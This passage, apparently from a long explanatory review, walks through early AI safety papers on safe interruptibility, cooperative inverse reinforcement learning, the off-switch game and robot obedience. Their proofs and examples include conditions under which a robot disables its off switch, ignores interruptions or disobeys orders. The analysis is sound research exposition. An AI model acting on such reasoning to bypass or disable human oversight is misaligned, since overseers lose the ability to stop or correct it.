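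If both constants are 1, the robot ignores 10% of button presses in a state it has visited 100 times, and 1% after 10,000 visits. The paper also gives a schedule that depends only on the time t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. If c′ = 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps, which is a high failure rate for an emergency stop. A smaller c′ lowers this rate but makes the robot learn more slowly.

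The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if, for example, a robot can fall off a cliff and break. Yet Orseau and Armstrong suggest preventing irreversible accidents as one use of their method.

### An ideal agent in any computable environment

Q-learning and Sarsa don't work in a world where the agent may never return to an earlier situation, so the last theorem concerns a far more general agent. The natural candidate was AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal intelligence.

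AIXI is unsuitable because it may not learn to act well even if nobody interrupts it. The definition of safe interruptibility covers every initiation function, including one that is always 0, so a safely interruptible agent must be asymptotically optimal when it is never interrupted. Orseau had already proved that AIXI isn't. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI in an arbitrary routine by the same threat of zero reward that constrained the players of matching pennies.

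With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent might assign about 91% probability to this threat. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can fix this.

Orseau and Armstrong instead adapted an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed for all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a numbered list of these environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has observed. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a run of log t random actions.

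Single random actions would not be enough. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down" gives 0 until the agent has taken it many times in a row, after which it gives 1. An agent that tries "down" only once in a while will never find this out. But an agent that makes long trials loses reward whenever "down" would never give 1, and it has to keep making them forever in case it would. So no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments, at least with ordinary discounting.

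No deterministic program can achieve even the weak version. For any such program, there is a computable environment that uses a copy of the program to predict each of its actions and gives a reward of 1 only for the other action, so the program never gets any reward. Lattimore and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because no program can carry out its search for the first environment that fits its observations.

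Interruptions can cut bursts of exploration short, so Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent, raising the probability of starting one from 1/t to roughly 1/(2√t). At the original rate, they would have needed θₜ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which they called "unsatisfyingly slow". After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 38% of interruptions. More frequent bursts let them use θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which lowers the share to about 7%. They also stopped the agent from changing its plan between bursts, mainly to simplify the proof.

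With these changes, the agent is weakly safely interruptible in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof is roughly as follows. The agent moves down its list only when an observation contradicts its current model. No observation can contradict the true environment, so the agent never moves past it, and after a finite time it settles on some model for good. Suppose this model is wrong and the agent keeps losing a substantial amount of reward because of it. Then, again and again, some sequence of actions of limited length would expose the error. The agent explores without interruption for long enough infinitely often, so it eventually performs such a sequence by chance. That would rule out the model, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it.

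The paper uses this theorem to argue against Omohundro and Bostrom. The theorem shows that great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption, because this agent learns to act almost optimally in a vast range of worlds and has no reason to protect itself from the button. But the result depends on the agent leaving interruptions out of its plans. Its models predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and the interruptions are part of its own policy, so no model includes them. The agent therefore plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses.

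The theorem doesn't cover a machine like Omohundro's chess robot, which foresees that someone may switch it off. In *Interruptibility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a co-author of *Corrigibility*, called *Safely Interruptible Agents* "groundbreaking" but similarly argued that it does not help with an AI that foresees an interruption before ever experiencing one. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

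### The limits that the paper states

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent's reward function is correct. Interruptions then carry no information about the task, and the agent loses nothing by learning to ignore them. If the reward function is wrong, however, interruptions may be the best evidence of the mistake. For example, if someone keeps stopping the warehouse robot because it crushes boxes, but the reward function doesn't account for crushed boxes, a safely interruptible robot will learn to keep crushing them. MIRI described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility, and pointed out that corrigibility in superintelligent systems matters mainly when their goals are incorrect.

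All the guarantees hold only in the limit. They don't bound how long the bias from interruptions lasts, so a robot might avoid its button for years and still satisfy the definition. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how long the bias lasts in practice either. Its conclusion leaves open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantees.

Orseau and Armstrong also didn't know whether every learning method can be repaired easily, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search methods adjust the policy directly according to how much reward it earns, without the table of action values that makes Sarsa simple to repair. The paper doesn't cover several agents learning side by side, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addressed in 2017.

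The last open problem is scheduled interruption. If people switch a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, it should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again might start lifting a heavy load at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong thought this case might need "a completely different solution", because the agent has to expect the interruption and plan for it.

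## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NIPS 2016

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the robot already has the correct reward function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the person knows the reward function, and the robot has to learn it while working for her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with his advisers, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. They presented it at NIPS in Barcelona in December 2016.

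The paper meets the narrow test for "first" more clearly than "Safely Interruptible Agents" does. It opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, cites Bostrom for the long-term implications for AI "and its relationship to humanity", and returns to Wiener at the end. It also mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants as short-term uses. Its last sentence expresses a preference for designing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" over putting a specific purpose into them. None of the paper's theorems proves such convergence, so this is a hope for later work.

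### Two objections to plain IRL

One of the paper's examples of a bad reward function comes from a textbook that Russell co-wrote. If a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. IRL seems to avoid this problem, because a robot could infer a person's reward function from her behaviour and act on it, so nobody would have to write it down. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had two objections to this approach.

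The first objection is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. An IRL program can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but they don't want the robot to want coffee too. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. It should instead have the coffee ready while she washes her face. The objection is easily met by giving the robot one permanent goal, to maximise the person's reward, so that what it learns about her only makes it better at pursuing that goal.

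The second, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under supervision. In plain IRL the person has no reason to teach and the robot can only watch.

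### The components of the game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, describes the whole situation as a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later illustrated it with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The robot doesn't know which, and she can't simply tell it. A CIRL game has these components:

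- S is the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state records how much of each ingredient is ready.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Each can prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for one thing the human might want, here a recipe.
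- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players. It is 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They share the same reward, but the robot can't use it to infer θ, because its policy may depend only on the states and actions so far. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected discounted reward.

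The human teaches and the robot learns if doing so increases their reward, though the definition doesn't require either. For example, a human who wants soup benefits from reaching for the tomatoes early, because the robot can then help make it, and the robot benefits from watching what she reaches for.

The definition also makes several assumptions. It assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind, unlike the smokers and donut eaters in Evans and colleagues' work. The true θ has to be in Θ, or the robot can never learn it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that many real failures come from features missing from that set, and gave the example of Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. Finally, the definition assumes that engineers can build a robot whose goal is the human's reward. Economists study a similar problem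 between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own. The robot in CIRL has none, so the only thing that can go wrong between the players is that it doesn't know θ. This leaves out Omohundro and Bostrom's worry about a machine that already has the wrong goal and protects it.

### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard. When several agents share a goal but each sees different things, the problem is a decentralised POMDP, and each agent has to consider everything the others might have seen. An agent that gets one of two private signals at every step has about a million possible histories after 20 steps. General algorithms for such problems take time that grows doubly exponentially, so they are practical only for tiny cases.

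A CIRL game is easier because it contains only one secret, θ, and that secret never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP with a single agent. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ. In the kitchen, the instructions might be:

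- Robot: prepare bread.
- Human: prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup.

The coordinator gives the human a rule for choosing her action based on θ, the reward parameter that only she knows. If the rule has her prepare tomatoes only when she wants soup, the coordinator learns that she wants soup when she prepares them. Each hidden state of the coordinator's POMDP is a world state paired with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, however long the game lasts. The paper's first theorem is that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

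So the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its belief about θ. In any POMDP, two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects, so the agent needs to remember only the belief. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees and can therefore work out the coordinator's belief. It has to remember which ingredients are ready and how likely soup now is, but not whether the human took the tomatoes at the second step or the third. The human has seen the same events, so she can also work out the robot's belief and choose actions that will change it.

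After the reduction, the coordinator must choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules, a number that grows exponentially with the number of recipes. With four human actions and two recipes there are 16 rules, which combine with the robot's four actions to give 64 choices at each step. With ten recipes there are about 4.2 million choices. The paper acknowledges that the problem "may still be very challenging", and Malik and colleagues later removed the exponential factor with a faster algorithm.

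### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main result concerns apprenticeship, in which the human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. Its example is a game in which the two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each player moves once, and rewards are not discounted.

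The robot sees no more actions from the human, so it has to act on what it learned from the one it saw. The reward is linear in θ, so the average reward over the robot's belief equals the reward at the average θ. By the second theorem, the robot should therefore act as if the average θ were the true one.

If the human is an "expert" in the IRL sense, she picks whatever gives the most reward on her own move. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

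Now let θ be 0.49, so that the human cares almost equally about the two. She knows how the robot will respond and compares her options:

- Two staples: 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 from her own move, then 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 from the robot's. The total is 46.92.
- One of each: 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 from her own move, then 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50 from the robot's. The total is 51.

By giving up 0.02 on her own move she gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, starting with two staples leads to 92 staples in total and is worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each leads to 51 of both and is worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when

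92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

Similarly, two paperclips are worth 92θ, which equals 51 at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. So the human does best to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

This proves the third theorem, that there are apprenticeship games in which expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. In such games, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert policy and br(π) is the best response to π. One referee doubted the written proof, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. The result matters to engineers because a robot designed to expect expert behaviour gives its users a reason to behave differently. The paper notes that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cites an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

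In this example the violation does no harm. If the robot learns the human's new rule, it will infer from one of each that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The average θ is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. Its other two responses don't change either, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and the gain in this one is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and her robot earn 69 between them, while the human who teaches earns about 69.27. Teaching does better in only 11% of cases, by at most 5.

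In the reviews on the NIPS page for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one referee asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different actions. In the office example, it does. If both could make only two items, the human's best action would also be the robot's, and the robot could copy her. But copying works only when the robot's task is the same as the one in the demonstration. The experiment in the second half of the paper gives the robot the same moves as the human but a different starting point.

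### Demonstrations on a grid

The experiment takes place on a grid map. A few landmarks each have a feature that is strongest at the landmark and fades with distance, and the reward on a square is a sum of these features weighted by θ. Each weight is drawn at random between −1 and 1, so some landmarks raise the reward nearby and others lower it. The human and the robot both know where the landmarks are, but only the human knows the weights. During the first half of the game, the human starts in the middle of the map and moves while the robot watches. The robot then starts on a random square and moves by itself.

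The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes better paths are more likely but not certain. It adds up how much of each feature the human's path collects, and looks for weights that would lead people to collect similar amounts on average. The instructive human takes advantage of this. She chooses the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets how much the penalty counts. If η is 0, she only maximizes her reward, as an ordinary expert would. The method only approximates a best response, because calculating how much reward the robot would later lose from each possible path takes too long.

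The paper illustrates the difference with a map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little more than where the maximum is. The instructive human visits both areas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 sets of weights for maps with three features and 500 for maps with ten, and ran both kinds of demonstration on each set. They used three measures, and lower is better on all of them. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The KL divergence compares the paths that the true and inferred weights make likely. The third measure is the squared distance between the true and inferred weights themselves. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, Hadfield-Menell (2021), *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same averages:

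| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The three measures didn't agree closely (Cronbach's α, which measures such agreement, was 0.47), so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested each one separately with an analysis of variance. They report in the proceedings that the instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001 each time. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with three features than with ten, which they took as a sign that three weights are easier to teach.

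With ten features, teaching cuts the regret by almost three quarters but the squared distance by only 13%. The robot acts much better even though its estimate of the weights is still poor. In the office example, the robot similarly does well by treating a θ of 0.49 as 0.5.

These effects are large, but no people took part in the experiments. The "human" is a program that knows the true weights and the robot's learning method. The tiny p-values only rule out luck in the choice of weights. The expert is also at a disadvantage because she gets only one demonstration from one starting point, and several from different parts of the map would reveal more of what she values. The paper predicts that experienced users of such systems will try to teach them rather than just perform the task. Hadfield-Menell offered Filan some anecdotal support. He knew people who avoid clicking on things because a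 recommender system would then show them more of the same, and he could give robots better information because he knew what mistakes they were likely to make.

A second experiment varied how rational the robot expects the human to be. Maximum-entropy IRL sets this with a parameter λ, which plays the same role as the noise level α in the restaurant program. If λ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the human's path. If λ is very large, the robot expects a perfect path, but many different weights have the same perfect path, so the human can't show which weights are hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the instructive human's regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that allows for some mistakes is easier to teach because it can learn from a detour.

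### The coordination problem

The reduction to a single coordinator assumes somebody can program both players. The paper calls this "clearly infeasible in reality" for the human, and leaves open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies. It also defers the case where several pairs of policies are equally good.

In the office example, suppose the players have settled on a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If θ is 0.1, the human makes two paperclips, worth 0.2, and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 81. The total is 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 they would earn with the natural code. But if the human alone went back to making two staples, the robot would make 90 paperclips and the total would fall to 10.8. The robot can't gain by switching alone either, so neither has a reason to leave the worse code.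 In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of mutual best responses a "pedagogic equilibrium" and proves, with a different example, that it need not be the best pair available.

If the players never settle on a code, a human who uses the natural one with a robot that uses the reversed one gets 10.8 instead of the 82.8 she could have had. Hadfield-Menell discussed this danger with Filan, who had pointed out that a human with a keyboard could type out her whole reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Even in a maze with three squares, a person could spell out her preferences in binary by stepping left and right. Such codes can carry any amount of information, but a robot that decodes them wrongly may act arbitrarily badly, and might even minimise her reward. Imitating someone who is simply trying to solve the maze conveys less information but is much safer, because it relies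 only on people doing roughly what they want, and small mistakes in the demonstration tend to have small effects.

CIRL improves on plain IRL by having the human teach the robot, but this teaching also makes it more dependent on a correct model of the human. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), including Hadfield-Menell, studied how robots can avoid failures caused by poor coordination with their users. They expected the answers to help with advanced AI as well.

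Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the equilibria of a CIRL game should be interpreted "carefully". He thought they were most useful for finding the limits of what a person can communicate. If the robot still doesn't know part of the reward when both players do their best, it needs more interaction or information before deployment. In the office game, for example, the best pair of policies has the human make two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2, so the robot can't tell those values apart. Hadfield-Menell said these limits were part of the motivation for the paper, but were not something one could "get through peer review in 2015".

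## The off-switch game and robot obedience at IJCAI 2017

In a CIRL game, the human can teach the robot but cannot stop it. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four Berkeley researchers, gives her an off switch and gives the robot a way to disable it. The robot's goal is to do what she wants, but it is uncertain what that is. The paper shows that the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain enough and she makes good enough decisions.

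The paper easily meets the narrow test for "first". Its introduction quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people controlling thinking machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It then repeats Omohundro's argument that a machine may resist being switched off, in Russell's short version: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The human in the game can also represent the whole human race, and the robot can represent all AI systems together.

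An early version of *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at an AAAI workshop in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, about two weeks before IJCAI's deadline. IJCAI met in Melbourne in August, and its proceedings list the paper under the main track.

### The incentive to wait

The robot is considering an action, such as repainting the human's kitchen, that is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

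- Act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. This yields U.
- Switch itself off. This yields 0.
- Wait. The robot announces its plan and leaves the switch working. If she presses it, the result is 0, and if she lets the robot go ahead, the result is U.

As in any CIRL game, both players get the same payoff.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(U)U]. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between this and the better of the two alternatives:

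- Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting for her yields max{U, 0}. This is always at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks that the action could be good or bad, Δ is strictly positive. This is the paper's first theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here, the robot learns from her choice whether U is positive or negative.

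For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a rational human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So Δ is 4, the expected harm that she prevents (0.4 × 10). A robot that is 99% sure the action is good still does better by waiting, with an expected value of 9.9 rather than 9.8.

An agent with utility indifference would give up nothing to keep its button working, but this robot would give up as much as 4.

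### Lightning, mistakes and certainty

The result requires the human's decision to be related to U. Suppose instead that lightning might cut the robot's power, so the robot can act with probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. In the example, with p = 0.5, waiting yields 1 and acting yields 2.

People fall somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

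0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting still yields 2, so the robot prefers to act once e exceeds 0.4. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot believes the action is good with probability q, where q is at least one half, waiting yields 10q − 10e and acting yields 20q − 10. Acting is better if e is greater than 1 − q. The robot waits as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is 99% sure the action is good will bypass a human who errs 2% of the time.

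A robot that is completely certain of U has nothing to learn from her. From the definition of Δ:

- If U ≥ 0: Δ = Uπ(U) − U = −U(1 − π(U))
- If U < 0: Δ = Uπ(U) − 0 = Uπ(U)

Neither expression can be positive, and unless U is 0, each equals 0 only if she is sure to make the right choice. So a robot that is certain of U never gains by waiting, and any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason not to wait. In that case, it disables the switch if it is certain that the action is good and switches itself off if it is certain that the action is bad.

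The paper draws the same conclusion, but its equation 4 swaps the two cases, giving −U(1 − π(U)) for negative U and Uπ(U) for positive U. Both expressions would then be at least 0 for any human, however irrational, which contradicts the corollary the equation is supposed to prove. The corollary itself is correct.

An off switch can be useful even if the robot knows the human's utility function exactly. The paper points out in a footnote that the robot might still lack some fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

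### The Gaussian theorem

A fixed error rate is unrealistic, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, and β measures how poor her judgement is. If β = 5, she has an 88% chance of approving an action worth 10, but a 55% chance of approving an action worth 1. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her choice approaches a coin toss.

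The robot's belief about U is now a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The paper's second theorem gives the incentive to wait:

- Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(correction)

A correction occurs when the human overrides what the robot would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the off switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting it act. The term |μ|Pr(correction) is what the robot would lose on average if corrections happened at random.

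The other term, the gain from her judgement, is the average slope of π multiplied by the robot's uncertainty, σ². The slope, π′, measures how much more likely she is to approve an action when it is slightly better. It is multiplied by σ² because good judgement is most valuable when the robot knows little. If the average slope is negative, she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, and the robot never gains by waiting.

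The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed U, that E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]),

where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and the term μE[π(U)] that remains equals −|μ|Pr(correction). The paper's own proof sketch contains another exchange of the positive and negative cases, but the theorem is correct as stated.

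For example, let μ = 2 and β = 5, and compare a very uncertain robot with a more confident one:

| | σ = 10 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from her judgement | 2.99 | 0.19 |
| Loss if corrections were random | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Δ | 2.11 | −0.62 |

The human and the robot's average estimate are the same in both columns, but the uncertain robot waits for her while the confident one bypasses her. With a perfectly rational human, Δ would be 3.07 for the uncertain robot and 0.17 for the confident one, so both would wait.

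The paper illustrates the confident case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is drive safely to school (σ is small), and a toddler could hardly understand a problem with the car's driving, let alone respond to it properly (β is large). The paper adds that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

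The car's confidence is justified, but the theorem doesn't require it to be. An off switch is most useful when a robot is confident by mistake. But μ and σ both describe what the robot believes, so such a robot has the same incentive to bypass its user as one that is confident for good reason.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues soon objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the normal distribution and the formula for human error are unrealistic, though the theorem about rational humans doesn't depend on either.

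### The cost of too much uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors argue against making a robot as uncertain as possible to get it to defer. They analyze a variant of the game in which the robot gets a noisy observation of what the customer wants, and a designer can program it to treat this observation as less reliable than it is. They calculate that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces.

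This can happen in the earlier example. Suppose the evidence justifies 99% confidence that the action is good, and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.8 on average, and waiting 8.9. If the designer makes the robot only 60% confident, it will calculate that acting is worth 2 and waiting 5, so it will wait and lose 0.9 on average.

The loss is larger if the robot has many possible actions, since it also has to choose which one to propose. A human with an off switch can reject a bad proposal but can't turn it into a good one. The paper concludes that oversight will likely be harder to secure as the AI's decisions become more complex.

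### The human as the only source of information

"The Off-Switch Game" describes an "important limitation" of its model: the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision whether to press the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot in the first example could run a test that reveals U exactly. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting for her yields 5, while disabling the switch, running the test and then deciding yields 6. The robot is still uncertain and still has the same goal as the human, but it now has a reason to disable the switch.

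This is close to Soares and colleagues' objection that an agent uncertain about its goal might experiment on people to find out what the goal is, and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The off-switch game avoids the problem by leaving out every way of learning except the switch.

The game also consists of a single decision. Over a longer period, a robot would see many human choices and become more certain. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors left the sequential case to future work, along with the effects of a wrong model of the human. Another paper at the same conference studied both in a related setting.

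### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and can decide whether to obey each one. Smitha Milli wrote it with three of the four researchers who wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. The introduction cites Bostrom for the "potentially catastrophic threats to humanity" that capable but disobedient machines might pose, so the paper also passes the narrow test.

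*Should Robots be Obedient?* is listed in IJCAI's proceedings under the "AI and autonomy track", not the main track. The autonomy track had its own chair, Michael Luck, and IJCAI invited technical, philosophical, legal and social papers for it.

In the paper's model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot then chooses which action to carry out. As in the CIRL grid experiment, the reward is a sum of features weighted by θ, which only the human knows. She is again noisily rational. Milli and her co-authors mostly studied a simplified version in which the robot's actions don't affect later steps.

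"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with a robot that uses the orders to estimate θ and then does what is best according to its estimate. The paper measures the second robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns on average compared with following every order.

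A simple example is a robot that serves coffee or tea to a human who always prefers the same drink but orders the other one by mistake 20% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which she prefers, so it obeys her first order, which is its only evidence. If she orders coffee three times and then tea, the odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers coffee, so it brings her coffee. A robot that always obeys serves the right drink 80% of the time. As a robot that infers her preference sees more orders, the share of right drinks it serves approaches 100%, and the share of orders it obeys falls towards 80%.

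Milli and her co-authors proved that this holds generally. The best robot acts on the average θ under its current beliefs, and on average it never does worse than an obedient one, because it could always obey if that were best. It is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. In that case, every θ that fits her orders so far also makes her latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she isn't perfectly rational, the robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns θ, it eventually follows only optimal orders.

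These guarantees assume that the robot has the right model of the human and averages over all possible values of θ. This averaging can take too much computation in complex settings, so Milli and her co-authors examined a robot that instead uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the single θ under which the orders are most probable.

The simpler robot has two advantages. First, it obeys the human's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one, as long as the designer allows large enough weights. The paper calls this giving people the "benefit of the doubt". The optimal robot might not obey, because its prior beliefs can outweigh a single order. Second, the simpler robot chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how rational the human is. A wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong β can change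 the optimal robot's choices, because β determines how quickly the human's orders outweigh its prior beliefs.

### Missing and extra features

In the experiments, each run began with 10 random weights, and each step offered 10 actions with random features. The human's β was 2. The best of the 10 actions was worth about 4.7 on average, compared with 0 for a randomly chosen one. Over 100 steps, the maximum likelihood robot earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. Its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal.

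Milli and her co-authors also tried β values of 1, 2, 5 and 10. The less rational the human was, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying her. But her orders also revealed less about θ, so the robot took longer to achieve that gain.

They then gave the robot a wrong list of features. The true number was 10, and the robot assumed anything from 1 to 20. They measured its performance at the start, after 10 steps and after 100 steps, and presented the results in graphs:

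- With extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list. It still earned more than an obedient robot, and its advantage still converges to the maximum.
- With missing features, it obeyed less than it should have. Its advantage could be negative, which means that its user would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

The coffee robot shows why missing features are worse than irrelevant ones. Suppose the human wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, three quarters of her orders are in the morning, and the robot ignores the time of day. It will come to treat her tea orders as mistakes and always serve coffee, which is right 75% of the time, while an obedient robot is still right 80% of the time. Further orders only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. If it considered an irrelevant feature, such as the color of the cup, it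 would have more ways to interpret an order, but it would learn in time that the color doesn't matter. The abstract of Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes the misalignment from missing features as persistent, because the robot continues to take suboptimal actions indefinitely.

Milli and her co-authors proposed a way for a robot to detect the problem. It obeys the first 10 orders unconditionally. For each one, it also estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If it is often no, some features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the experiments, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

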